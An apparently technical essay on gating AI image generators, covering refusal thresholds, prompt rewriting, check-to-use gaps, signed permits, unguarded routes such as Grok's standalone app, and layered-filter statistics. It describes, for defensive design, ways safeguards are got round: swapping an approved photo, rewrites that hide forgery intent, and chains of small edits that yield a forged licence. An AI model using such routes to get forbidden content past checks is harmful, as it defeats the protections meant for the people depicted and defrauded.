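They tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. On a scale of effect size from 0 to 1, the choice of model had an effect of 0.91 on d′. The kind of prompt had an effect of 0.08 on d′ and 0.29 on c. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. Clearer prompts led to more refusals but did not reliably improve d′.

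The average c was 0.302 under the prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 under those that stressed answering. At a d′ of 2.4, which is typical of the study, a model would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones under the first set of prompts, and about 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones under the second. If the poster service tightens its judge's instructions, the judge will therefore block more forged licences but also more dogs' licences. A judge that is better at telling the two apart could improve on both. There is less evidence for the newest models, since GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 of the requests used for this analysis.

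### Refusal tokens

A developer who can train the upstream model can teach it to include the verdict in its replies. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on replies that began with one of two special tokens, which marked the reply as a refusal or an answer. The trained model starts every reply by predicting one of these tokens. Code can compare the refusal token's probability with a threshold, and the model refuses when the probability is higher. Changing the threshold makes the model stricter or more lenient without retraining it.

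The test questions included unsafe requests, requests that were incomplete or impossible to answer, and harmless questions that resembled them. With T set to 0.1, the model refused all the unsafe requests, up from 99.5% under normal sampling, but it also refused 22.8% of the harmless lookalikes, up from 13.3%. The researchers also trained a version with a separate refusal token for each of five categories. Lowering the threshold for two categories raised refusals in those categories by about 5 and 8 percentage points, while refusals of the lookalikes rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. The poster service could use this method to set a low threshold for forged documents and a higher one for brand names.

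The token doesn't always match the text that follows it. Of 1,048 replies that began with the refusal token, a judge model classed 29 as answers, many of them disclaimers followed by an answer. Of 323 that began with the answer token, it classed 46 as refusals. A gate that relied on the token would run the generator in those 46 cases, even though the model had refused in words.

Most developers can't train the model they use, but if its interface returns token probabilities, they can get a similar number from the probability of "deny" in the decision field.

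### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an order breaks the rules, C_a the cost of wrongly allowing an order and C_d the cost of wrongly denying one. Allowing the order has an expected cost of p × C_a, because it is a mistake only if the order breaks the rules. Denying it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_d. The gate should deny when allowing costs more:

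p × C_a > (1 − p) × C_d

p × (C_a + C_d) > C_d

p > C_d / (C_a + C_d)

If allowing a forged licence does 50 times as much harm as denying a lost dog poster, the gate should deny any order whose probability of a violation is above 1/51, or about 2%. For 100 orders with a 3% probability each, denying them all would block 97 harmless orders, for a total harm of 97, while allowing them all would let through three violations, for a total harm of 3 × 50 = 150. If a later check on the finished picture caught 80% of forged licences, the average harm from a wrong "allow" would fall to about 10 and the threshold would rise to about 9%.

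The formula works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the orders with a p of 2% break the rules. The probability of a refusal token measures how likely the model is to refuse, which isn't quite the same as how likely the order is to break the rules. Jain and colleagues found it unreliable even as a measure of refusal. The average gap between the predicted probability of a refusal and how often the model refused was 0.27, and a simple correction reduced it only to 0.23. They also tested thresholds in steps of 0.1, so their results provide little evidence about a threshold of 2%.

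The poster service would need to check p against its own orders. It could have people label a few thousand past orders, group them by the model's p and count the violations in each group. If 5% of the orders with a p near 1% turn out to be forgeries, the service has to lower its threshold.

### Rewriting as a third outcome

Some orders fit neither "allow" nor "deny". A customer might want a poster of a realistic driving licence, with her friend's name and photo, for his eighteenth birthday. The service can't print that, but it could offer a cartoon licence with "Happy 18th" across the front. This is a safe completion, which changes a disallowed request into a permitted one instead of refusing it. Gupta and Tanwisuth count safe completion as a separate outcome, along with asking the user to clarify. They point out that standard tests often score a clarifying question as a refusal.

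The poster service could add a "rewrite" value to its decision field. The gate would still block the original order, and a language model would write a new prompt.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, built a system of this kind called VALOR. It rewrites a prompt only if one of its detectors finds a problem:

- A word list catches blocked terms.
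- A similarity test compares the prompt with known unsafe phrases.
- Another similarity test looks for combinations that are unsuitable together, such as pole dancing in a parliament.
- A grammar parser looks for prompts that forbid something unsafe, such as "naked running is forbidden", because image generators handle negation badly.

A language model then rewrites the prompt using instructions specific to the type of problem, and VALOR uses the new version only if it passes another safety check. If the picture is still unsafe, VALOR adds a phrase such as "in artistic illustration style" to the prompt and runs the generator again.

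With Stable Diffusion 1.4, VALOR raised the share of safe images from 83.2% to 99.6% for prompts from the forum 4chan, and from 67.9% to 92.7% for a set of sexual prompts. Zhao and colleagues call these the best results in their comparison, but a method that removes concepts from the generator scored 92.9% on the sexual prompts. The language model added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

The detectors mainly prevent unnecessary rewrites of harmless prompts. When the researchers removed them and rewrote every prompt, 97.3% of the images were safe, compared with 96.8% for the full system, but all the harmless prompts were rewritten too. The full system rewrote only 6.5% of harmless prompts, though it missed 11.2% of unsafe ones. Small differences in safety are weak evidence here, because the paper reports the unprotected generator's score on this task as 91.5% in one table and 84.9% in another.

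VALOR's rewriter works from the text alone. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue that the text isn't enough, because a prompt can look safe and still produce a harmful picture. One of their examples is a high bridge with a sign that says "take the leap". Their refiner, a model that can read both text and images, looks at the prompt and the resulting picture, then either keeps the picture or writes a new prompt, for up to three rounds. In the bridge example, it changed the sign to "Welcome to the adventure."

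The researchers trained the refiner on decisions by GPT-4.1, then rewarded it for pictures that were safe and close to the original request. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, 49% of images were inappropriate with no refiner, 24% with an earlier text-only refiner, 18% with one round of the new method and 13% with three. The pictures matched the original prompts slightly less closely after three rounds than after one. One of the two classifiers that measured safety also supplied part of the training reward, so the gains may be overstated.

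This design has two weaknesses as a gate. It runs the generator on the customer's original prompt before it judges anything, so the forged licence exists from the start. It also returns the final picture after the last round without another check, so it fails open.

Rewriting a prompt also creates a new risk, because the new version may keep the disallowed content and remove only the words that reveal it. For example, "a fake driving licence with a false birth date" might become "a photorealistic identity card with a crest, a portrait and the birth date 4 May 2004". A word list would flag the original but pass the rewrite, even though the rewrite would produce a more convincing forgery.

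The poster service should therefore treat a rewritten prompt as a new order. A model that didn't write the prompt should judge it and answer only "allow" or "deny", so that the service can't keep rewriting until something gets through. That model should also see the original order, because "an identity card with a portrait" looks more suspicious beside a request for a false birth date. The customer should approve the new version before the service prints it, because she asked for a realistic licence and would be paying for a cartoon instead.

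## Making the verdict cover what is actually generated

A correct verdict helps only if it concerns the picture the generator is about to make. Even if its judge makes no mistake, the poster service can print a forged licence when the prompt changes after the check, a request reaches the generator by a path without a gate, or the generator starts before the verdict arrives.

### The gap between check and use

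*CWE-367*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a product that checks a resource before using it, but the resource can change between the check and the use. Security engineers call this weakness "time of check to time of use".

One of MITRE's examples is a program with administrator rights that edits files for ordinary users. It calls one function to check whether the user may write to a file and a second to open it, passing the file's name to both. Between the two calls, the user can replace the file with a link to another file, which the program then opens with its own, greater rights. The check was correct when it ran, but it relied on a name that now leads to a different file.

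The poster service has the same flaw if its gate approves "the prompt of order 4127" and the generator service looks up that prompt again when it starts. If the customer edits the order in the meantime, the generator uses text that the gate never checked.

MITRE's best remedy is to lock the resource before checking it, so that the program uses exactly what it checked. Shortening the time between the check and the use makes an attack harder but doesn't fix the weakness. MITRE says that people rarely report cases that don't involve file links, but that such cases are likely to occur in code written to be secure.

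Some research examines this gap in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025), which is unrelated to Cartagena and Teixeira's similarly titled paper, introduces 66 tasks in which something an agent has checked may change before the agent acts. Three countermeasures together reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. A survey of security research on coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), lists just one other paper on the gap, about agents that use web browsers.

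A generator is easier to protect than these agents, which can't stop other people from changing a web page. The orchestrator already holds the prompt and the input images, so it can keep one copy that nothing else may alter.

### How approved content changes

Services often change prompts after the check to get better pictures. The poster service might add "photorealistic, sharp detail, official look" to every prompt. If the code adds these words after the verdict, the generator receives instructions for a convincing licence when the judge approved only a joke one. Shortening a prompt can do similar damage. The text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion reads only 77 tokens, so it would cut off the end of an eighty-word prompt, which might be where the dog is mentioned.

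NVIDIA's guide *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that safety checks that alter the input can give wrong results when run in parallel, because the outcome depends on which finishes first. If one check removes a real person's name while another judges the prompt, the second may judge the old wording.

Reference images need the same care. A customer could get approval for "a novelty licence with the attached photo" while the photo shows a spaniel, then replace it with his own portrait. If the order contains only the photo's web address, he can do this without changing the order, by putting a different photo at that address after the judge has downloaded the first. The user in MITRE's example similarly replaces a file but keeps its name.

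When a request is for an edit, most of the content is in the earlier picture. The instruction "Make the lettering sharper and change the year to 2004" contains nothing objectionable, but whether the service should follow it depends on the card being edited, so a judge that receives only the instruction can't decide.

A judge can also have the exact prompt and images but lack the conversation that explains them. Suppose a customer mentions that he is seventeen and wants to get into a club. A few messages later he asks for "a prop card for a school play", and the upstream model writes a prompt for an identity card with a crest, a portrait and a birth date. A separate judge that receives only this prompt may reasonably allow it. The upstream model had the earlier messages, which were evidence against the request, but missed or ignored them.

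Sending the judge everything creates another risk, because the judge may accept the customer's arguments or the upstream model's reasons for agreeing with them. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, in its advice on agents that do cybersecurity work, recommends giving a separate reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to evaluate it. For the poster service, the judge could receive the final prompt, the input images, the customer's own messages and the number of orders already denied in the conversation, but not the upstream model's replies.

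The service can test how much context its judge needs by running the judge on a few hundred past orders, with and without the earlier messages. People would first have to label those orders using the full conversation. Labels based on the prompt alone would count the prop card as harmless, so the test would show no benefit from the context.

### A permit for one picture

The generator service can ensure that the verdict matches the content by requiring a permit. The permit relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different string, and with a standard function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same string.

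For the dog's licence, the upstream model calls draw_poster and the customer uploads a photo of her spaniel. The orchestrator adds the house style, resizes the photo and makes any other changes now, because nothing may change afterwards. The judge receives the result and returns "allow". The gate then issues a signed permit, and the generator service checks it before drawing:

```
gate, after an "allow":
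    permit.id      = a new random number
    permit.order   = 4127
    permit.content = hash(prompt, input images, settings)
    permit.expires = now + 60 seconds
    signature      = sign(permit, gate_key)

generator service, on every request:
    reject unless signature is valid for permit
    reject unless now is before permit.expires
    reject unless hash(prompt, input images, settings) = permit.content
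    reject unless permit.id is unused, and mark it used in the same step
    run the model on the data just hashed
    deliver the picture only to permit.order
```

If a later rewrite drops the dog, or the customer uploads a new photo, the hash changes and the generator service rejects the request. It also rejects a second picture on the same permit, so a retry or a click on "another version" must go through the gate again. The settings belong in the hash because they include the number of pictures. The order number prevents the service from using one customer's permit for another customer, since the same prompt can deserve different verdicts in different conversations.

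Two lines of the code are easy to get wrong. If the service checks that a permit is unused and then marks it used in a separate step, two requests that arrive together can both pass, which is another instance of the gap between check and use. Also, "the data just hashed" has to mean the photo itself. If the service hashes the photo's web address and then downloads the photo, the customer can still switch the photo.

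The signature stops other programs from issuing their own permits. With a public-key signature, the gate signs permits with a private key, and the generator service needs only the public key, which can check permits but not create them. With a shared secret, which is simpler and faster, anyone who breaks into the generator service can issue permits too. In either case, the upstream model should not have access to the signing key, because it reads text from customers.

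A small product may not need any of this if its gate and generator run inside one program, because the gate can pass on the same unchangeable variable that the judge read. Permits are worth the trouble when the generator is a separate service that several programs can reach. If the generator belongs to an outside company, that company won't check the poster service's permits, so the poster service would put its own small program in front of the generator, give only that program the password, and check permits there. A permit can't cover changes the provider makes, such as the prompt rewriting that Microsoft's customers could not turn off for DALL·E 3.

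Permits will also block some harmless requests. For example, if a library strips a space from the end of the dog prompt, the hash changes and the permit fails. This would affect every request that passes through the library, so the engineers would soon notice.

A permit doesn't make the verdict any better. If the judge wrongly allows a forged licence, the generator will still draw it.

Permits also don't prevent a harmful series of permitted edits. A customer could start with the joke licence and ask for four changes:

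1. Replace the cartoon style with a photographic one.
2. Use a portrait of a man instead of the spaniel.
3. Change "Department of Good Boys" to the name of a real licensing authority.
4. Replace the paw print with a signature.

Each request looks minor and gets its own valid permit, but the final picture is a forged licence. The judge can catch this if it evaluates the whole picture that each edit would produce, not just the change. It would then have to deny the edit after which the card could pass for real. This check still fails if the customer orders a crest, a card background and a portrait as three separate posters and combines them at home.

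### Paths that skip the gate

Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation also applies to requests that bypass the gate. The poster service may have a page where staff call the generator directly, a second function called edit_poster that a new programmer forgot to connect to the gate, or a phone app with its own copy of the generator's password. A gate that exists only in the code behind the chat window can't block requests made in these ways. If the generator service itself requires permits, it rejects any request without one, wherever the request comes from.

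Software libraries can leave such paths open without the developer noticing. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, is a library for building systems in which language models call tools and hand work to one another. Its automatic checks are called guardrails. OpenAI says that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output, and tool guardrails only on the function tools the developer attaches them to.

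If the poster service has a receptionist agent that passes orders to a designer agent, an input guardrail on the designer never runs. An input guardrail on the receptionist checks the customer's message, but not the prompt that the designer writes later. A tool guardrail on draw_poster does check that prompt, and it can reject the call before the function runs. But according to the library's reference page, OpenAI's *Guardrails*, tool guardrails don't apply to hosted tools, so a team that replaced its own draw_poster with a hosted image tool would lose the check. For workflows with several agents, OpenAI advises putting the validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

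### The Grok restrictions of January 2026

The image restrictions on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, covered some routes to the generator before others. According to Mondaq's *A Grok And A Hard Place*, a summary of an investigation by Canada's privacy commissioner, people could reach Grok through the social network X, the @Grok account there, and a standalone app. In late December 2025, X added a feature for editing pictures on the platform, including those other people had posted. Users soon had Grok produce sexualised images of real women and children.

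On 9 January 2026, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the same day that the standalone app still made pictures for people without a subscription. Even on X, the limit stopped only free users who asked for an edit in a public reply to the chatbot, according to TechSpot, a technology news site. They could still use the feature on X's desktop site, or by long-pressing an image in X's app.

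Britain's media regulator opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Two days later X announced further restrictions, which Kapoor (2026) described in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* as a response to a global backlash. X's safety team said that, where such images are illegal, it would stop all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing through the Grok account and in Grok on X. Matthews (2026) noted in *The Washington Times* that the announcement didn't mention the standalone Grok site. Staff at The Verge could still edit images this way the next day, and Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, told Wired that he could still generate photorealistic nudity on Grok.com.

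*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports on a sample of 20,000 images that the @Grok account made between 25 December and 1 January. Around half depicted people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. But Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit images than Grok on X, including full nudity. A team that measured only the public account would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by four-fifths.

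The company did extend its limits to the standalone service. In October 2026, Ofcom reported in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had restricted standalone images of real people in revealing clothing around the time the investigation opened. At a hearing in Amsterdam on 12 March, xAI's lawyers said its stringent safeguards dated from 20 January and denied that Grok still allowed such images.

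The Dutch court doubted this, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). On 9 March, the day xAI and X sent a written denial, the Dutch organisation Offlimits made a sexualised video of a real person from a single photo. The court ordered the companies to stop or face a penalty of €100,000 a day each. The video is evidence that the safeguards were incomplete, but it doesn't show that a particular route lacked them.

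In June, Canada's privacy commissioner recommended suspending the image generator on X and in the standalone product until the company showed that its safeguards worked. The company refused but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. The company also disputed the commissioner's conclusions and claimed it had taken all reasonable steps. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the British case was still open in mid-October, with no finding that X had broken the law. X did not immediately respond to a request for comment that month, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

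These reports show that limits on one surface left others open for several days in January, but not why. The company may have overlooked some routes, or it may have chosen looser rules for its own app. The reason made little difference to the people in the pictures, because a user whom Grok refused on X could go to the website instead.

The law had a similar gap. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explained that the regulator could not investigate illegal images made by standalone Grok, because the Act mostly covers what people share with each other or find through search engines.

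The poster service can test for this by sending the same set of forbidden orders through the chat window, the phone app, the edit button and the staff page, and counting the pictures each one produces. If one count differs from the others, that route probably lacks a gate or applies a different rule.

### Checks that run at the same time as the model

A product can hide the delay of a check by starting the next step before the verdict arrives. OpenAI's Agents SDK does this by default. Its input guardrails run in parallel with the agent unless the developer sets `runInParallel` to false, which makes the agent wait. When a guardrail finds a problem, it triggers what the SDK calls a tripwire, an error that stops the run.

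By then, OpenAI warns, the model may already have consumed tokens or run tools, which in the poster service include draw_poster. The error stops further steps but doesn't undo finished ones, so the forged licence may already exist, and if the function also sends pictures to the printer, it may have been printed. OpenAI recommends blocking when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and running in parallel when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

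Suppose the guardrail takes 1 second, the upstream model needs 4 seconds to write its call and the generator takes 12. Running them one after another takes 17 seconds, and running the guardrail in parallel with the upstream model takes 16. The verdict normally arrives 3 seconds before the call, so the parallel version also blocks the forged licence. But under heavy load, the guardrail might take 6 seconds, and the generator would already have been running for 2 seconds when the verdict arrived, a problem that a test under light load would miss.

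It is better to run the guardrail alongside the upstream model and make the generator wait for both. This takes 16 seconds on a normal day and 18 on the busy one, and the generator never starts without a verdict. If the guardrail refuses, only the upstream model's few tokens of work are wasted. The check on the finished prompt can't start until the prompt is written, so it adds its own delay.

The guardrails in OpenAI's sample code can fail open. In the main example on the SDK's reference page, the tripwire triggers when the checking model classifies the request as something other than homework help, the opposite of what the rest of the example requires. OpenAI's guide to guardrails and human review has the correct condition. In both versions, if the checking model returns no output, the tripwire doesn't trigger and the request goes through. In the same guide, OpenAI advises failing closed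 in cybersecurity work when a review times out or becomes unavailable.

The SDK can also pause a run until a person approves a tool call. It records the call without executing it, and the application can store the paused run and resume it later. This prevents the generator from starting before the verdict, but the longer delay can make it more likely that the content changes after it is checked. If an employee approves the dog's poster on Monday morning and the run resumes from a stored web address, the photo at that address may have changed over the weekend. The employee's approval should therefore produce a permit with a hash, just as an automatic approval does.

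### Speech that plays during the check

With streamed speech, the user hears the output while the generator is still producing it. Suppose the poster service adds spoken birthday greetings that play in the browser, and its policy forbids recordings that pose as calls from a bank. If the upstream model writes the whole greeting first, the gate can judge the script and issue a permit covering the text and any voice sample, leaving only the sound to check. In a live conversation there is no finished script, so the service has to judge the speech as it is generated.

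A system can check generated speech in three ways. Blocking holds back the whole recording until the last check is complete. Buffering holds back a short piece, checks it and then plays it. Cancelling plays the speech immediately and cuts it off if a check fails.

Take a 30-second greeting from a generator that works at playing speed, with a checker that receives the audio in pieces of 2 seconds and needs half a second for each:

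| Method | Wait before the first sound | Forbidden speech the listener hears |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 30.5 seconds | None, if the checker recognises it |
| Buffering | 2.5 seconds | None, if the checker recognises it from the audio so far |
| Cancelling | Almost none | 0.5 to 2.5 seconds |

In both of the last two rows, the 2.5 seconds is the length of a piece plus the time to check it. Buffering delays the audio by that long for every customer. If the system cancels instead, a few listeners hear up to 2.5 seconds of forbidden speech, depending on where in the piece it begins. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 2.5 words a second, that is up to six words, enough for "your bank account has been frozen".

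If the service makes 10,000 greetings a day and 100 contain something forbidden, buffering makes customers wait about seven hours in total, but only 2.5 seconds each, which they barely notice. Cancelling avoids this delay but lets 100 people hear 1.5 seconds of forbidden speech on average. Buffering seems the better choice for a greeting card. In a conversation, a 2.5-second pause before every reply would make the product hard to use, so a developer might accept some exposure to forbidden speech.

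Shorter pieces reduce both problems but give the checker less to judge. A threat can begin as an ordinary sentence, and half a second of audio may contain only one word. The checker should therefore receive each new piece together with everything spoken before it. Even then, some speech becomes recognisable as forbidden only in its last words. By then a buffering system has played the rest, which only blocking can prevent.

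The trade-off is much milder if the generator produces audio faster than it plays. At five times playing speed, it produces the first 2-second piece in 0.4 seconds, and the verdict on that piece arrives at 0.9 seconds. The verdict on the second piece arrives by 1.4 seconds, before the listener reaches it at 2.9 seconds. A buffer of 0.9 seconds is enough for the whole greeting, because each later verdict arrives before playback reaches that piece.

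### Cancelling a video before delivery

Video generation is slow enough to make parallel checks attractive. Suppose a short clip takes 4 minutes to generate, the check on its prompt takes 5 seconds, and the customer receives nothing until the clip is finished. If the generator starts immediately and the service cancels the run when the check denies the prompt, the check adds no delay and no customer sees a forbidden clip. With 1,000 orders a day, of which the check denies 20, this wastes 100 seconds of generator time. Holding each run until its check finishes would avoid that waste but add 5,000 seconds of waiting for customers.

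A service could also judge a rough preview partway through, if its generator can output one. Stopping a bad run after two minutes saves half its cost. But if the service also shows the preview to the customer to make the wait feel shorter, the customer sees material that nobody has approved, which is the same problem as with streamed speech.

A cancellation request can fail. It may arrive after the clip is finished, or the queue manager may treat the cancelled run as a crash and restart it. If the service delivers every clip that hasn't been cancelled, either fault sends out a forbidden video. The service should instead deliver a clip only after receiving an explicit "allow" for delivery. The generator may then start without a verdict, but if the verdict is late or lost, the service won't deliver the clip.

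For some content, cancelling the run is too late. Ofcom said in a February 2026 statement that in Britain it is illegal to possess intimate images of children, real or artificial, and that from 6 February it would also be unlawful to create an intimate image of anyone without their consent, or to request one. A cancelled run may already have produced such an image. Where making the content is itself the offence or the harm, the check has to finish before the generator starts, and customers have to wait the extra 5 seconds.

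## Separate checks before and after the generator

A permit can't help if the judge mistakes a forged licence for a joke. The poster service can catch some of these mistakes by checking the generator's input and the finished picture. These checks work whether or not the upstream model has refused. A separate judge that reads the final prompt and images, as in the permit design, is already a kind of input check.

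### What each check can see

An input check has to cover text, images, and the two in combination. With Images 2.5, OpenAI began analyzing the uploaded images and the prompt together to catch malicious edits that neither reveals alone.

Stored images need a new check each time the service uses them. Images 2.6 can keep reference images so that users don't have to upload them again, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026). A customer's portrait may be harmless on a birthday card, but if he later asks for the same portrait on a driving licence, a check that runs only at upload will not run again.

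Some input checks look for known files. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists services that compare uploads with databases of known child sexual abuse images, using tools such as Meta's PDQ. Unlike the hash in a permit, PDQ's hashes are similar for similar pictures, so PDQ still matches a resized copy. It cannot detect new pictures, so the guide also lists classifiers for unknown material.

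Developers can check text against their own written policy using OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model anyone can download. It takes the policy and a message as input and classifies the message under that policy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. The poster service could write a policy that allows joke licences for animals but prohibits realistic ones for people, and change it later without training a new classifier.

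The output check is needed because the generator can add content that wasn't in the prompt. DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures that no prompt had named, and newer generators can add knowledge. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company asked the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to help, and the person asking would not have needed to know any of the details in them.

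An output check has more to cover when the generator makes video or animation. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists checks on the frames of the finished video, a transcript of its sound and a written description of the scene. If the poster service sold animated cards, checking only the first frame would miss a joke licence that becomes realistic half a second later.

### How OpenAI has described its first layer

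OpenAI has published descriptions of its image safeguards since 2023, and the first layer has changed from one to the next.

| Date and system | First layer | Checks that follow |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023, DALL·E 3 | ChatGPT declines to write an image prompt | Classifiers on the prompt and the picture, among others |
| March 2025, GPT-4o | The chat model declines to start image generation | Classifiers on the prompt and input images, then a check of the picture |
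| April 2026, Images 2.0 | Safety classifiers evaluate the request | A monitoring model checks all inputs, then the picture |
| September 2026, Images 2.5 | "LLM-based policy checks" evaluate the request | The same arrangement, plus the joint analysis of images and prompt |

In both 2026 cards, the first layer has the heading "Upstream Refusals", but OpenAI now attributes these refusals to checks that run before the image model and no longer mentions the chat model's decision to decline. The result of such a check is closer to a verdict that code can read. The chat model may still decline requests, since neither card rules it out, and part of the change may be in OpenAI's description rather than the system.

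The later layers have changed little. Since 2025, OpenAI has checked finished pictures with a multimodal model (one that reads both text and pictures) trained to reason about the company's content policies. In the 2026 systems, this model also checks the inputs, and a violation at either point blocks the picture.

### Misses multiply and false alarms add up

Suppose either of two checks can block a picture. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of forbidden pictures that the checks miss, and f₁ and f₂ the shares of permitted pictures that they wrongly block. If their errors are independent, then

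share of forbidden pictures that both miss = m₁ × m₂

share of permitted pictures that at least one blocks = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

Suppose each check misses 20% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 3% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent and either check can block a request, the two together miss 4% and wrongly block 5.9%. Adding the second check therefore lets through a fifth as many forged licences but wrongly blocks nearly twice as many harmless images, such as posters for lost dogs.

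The benefit shrinks if both checks make the same mistakes. If they missed exactly the same forged licences, the pair would still miss 20%. OpenAI published enough detail about Images 2.0 to measure this overlap. The company wrote prompts meant to produce violations and generated images from them. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. For every image that broke the rules, OpenAI then determined whether the prompt check and the image check would each have caught it. It did this for the standard mode and for thinking mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools such as web search before it generates an image.

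| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Image layer catches | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt layer catches | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| At least one layer catches | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both layers miss | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In standard mode, the image layer missed 87 of the 685 images (12.7%) and the prompt layer missed 156 (22.8%). If these errors were independent, both layers would miss 12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9% of the images, or about 20, but both missed 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 23.1% × 52.2% = 12.0%, or about 56 images, and both layers missed 58.

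The two layers' misses were therefore close to independent. When the image layer missed something in standard mode, the prompt layer caught it in 60 of 87 cases, or 69%, slightly below its usual 77.2%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. The misses probably overlap little because one layer checks text and the other checks an image, so a request that gets past one may still be caught by the other.

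In the live product, the prompt layer runs first. It would have stopped 529 of the 685 images before they were generated. The image layer would have caught 129 of the remaining 156, or 83%, slightly below its 87.3% success rate when used alone.

The table can't show errors that the grader shares with both layers. OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the monitor and ran the grader, so a type of picture that the policy allows and the monitor and grader both pass would not count as a violation.

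### Why thinking mode's filters catch less

The two layers caught 96.1% of violating images in standard mode and 87.5% in thinking mode. Unsafe images that got through made up 0.87% of all images in standard mode (27 of 3,112) and 0.84% in thinking mode (58 of 6,944). These shares are almost the same because a much smaller share of images broke the rules in thinking mode, which offset the higher miss rate.

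OpenAI attributes the smaller number of violations to training. The thinking model turns many disallowed requests into permitted ones (safe completion), while standard mode draws them unchanged. OpenAI does not explain why the layers then catch a smaller share of what is left. The model probably changes the obvious cases and leaves the subtle ones, which are also harder for the layers to catch.

In a hypothetical example, the poster service receives 100 orders for forged licences, 80 blatant and 20 subtle. Its checks catch 90% of the blatant orders and 60% of the subtle ones, so they catch 72 + 12 = 84 and miss 16. The service then adds an upstream model that turns 70 of the blatant orders and 5 of the subtle ones into cartoons. Of the remaining 10 blatant and 15 subtle orders, the same checks catch 9 + 9 = 18 and miss 7. The checks' success rate falls from 84% to 72% even though the checks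 haven't changed, while the number of forged licences mailed out falls from 16 to 7.

A team that tracks only the success rate of its filters could conclude from such figures that the filters had gotten worse. It should also track the share of all orders that end in a forbidden picture.

### The Images 2.5 figures

For Images 2.5, OpenAI sorted the result of each adversarial prompt by whether the system drew something safe, the safeguards blocked the request, or the user would have seen an unsafe image.

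| System | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0, for comparison | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Both new models had a lower share of unsafe images than Images 2.0, but neither difference was statistically significant, overall or in any category. Some categories are small. For example, the extremism percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, which would make the 2.56% for Images 2.0 a single image. Both new models also drew something safe more often and needed blocking less often, which is a clearer change.

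The category for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing is probably the most relevant to a service worried about forged documents. Both new models had their highest share of unsafe images in this category, at 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare, compared with 2.45% for Images 2.0. The differences between the models are again too small to mean much.

Only figures within the same card are comparable, because OpenAI used a different set of prompts in September and counted outcomes differently. Images 2.0 itself has 0.87% in the April card and 1.64% in the September card. The April card's 3.9% for Images 2.0 and the September card's 1.09% for Sunburst therefore don't show that the safeguards became almost four times as good. The 3.9% is also a share of violating images, while the 1.09% is a share of all prompts. The nearest April equivalent to the 1.09% is 0.87%, which would make Sunburst look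 worse, but the differences in prompts and counting make that comparison invalid too.

Both sets of figures come from the developer's own tests on prompts chosen to be difficult, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users see unsafe images. They also describe particular versions of a system that OpenAI keeps changing, and its *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for Images 2.6.

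### The cost in permitted pictures

Neither of the 2026 cards gives the share of permitted requests that the safeguards block. OpenAI last reported this in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which compared the later checks alone with the same checks plus refusals by the chat model. Its not_unsafe score is higher when the system produces fewer images that violate policy, and its not_overrefuse score is higher when the system refuses fewer permitted requests.

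| Test set | not_unsafe without and with chat refusals | not_overrefuse without and with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations by outside testers | 0.955 → 0.971 | 0.941 → 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | 0.969 → 0.975 | 0.899 → 0.830 |
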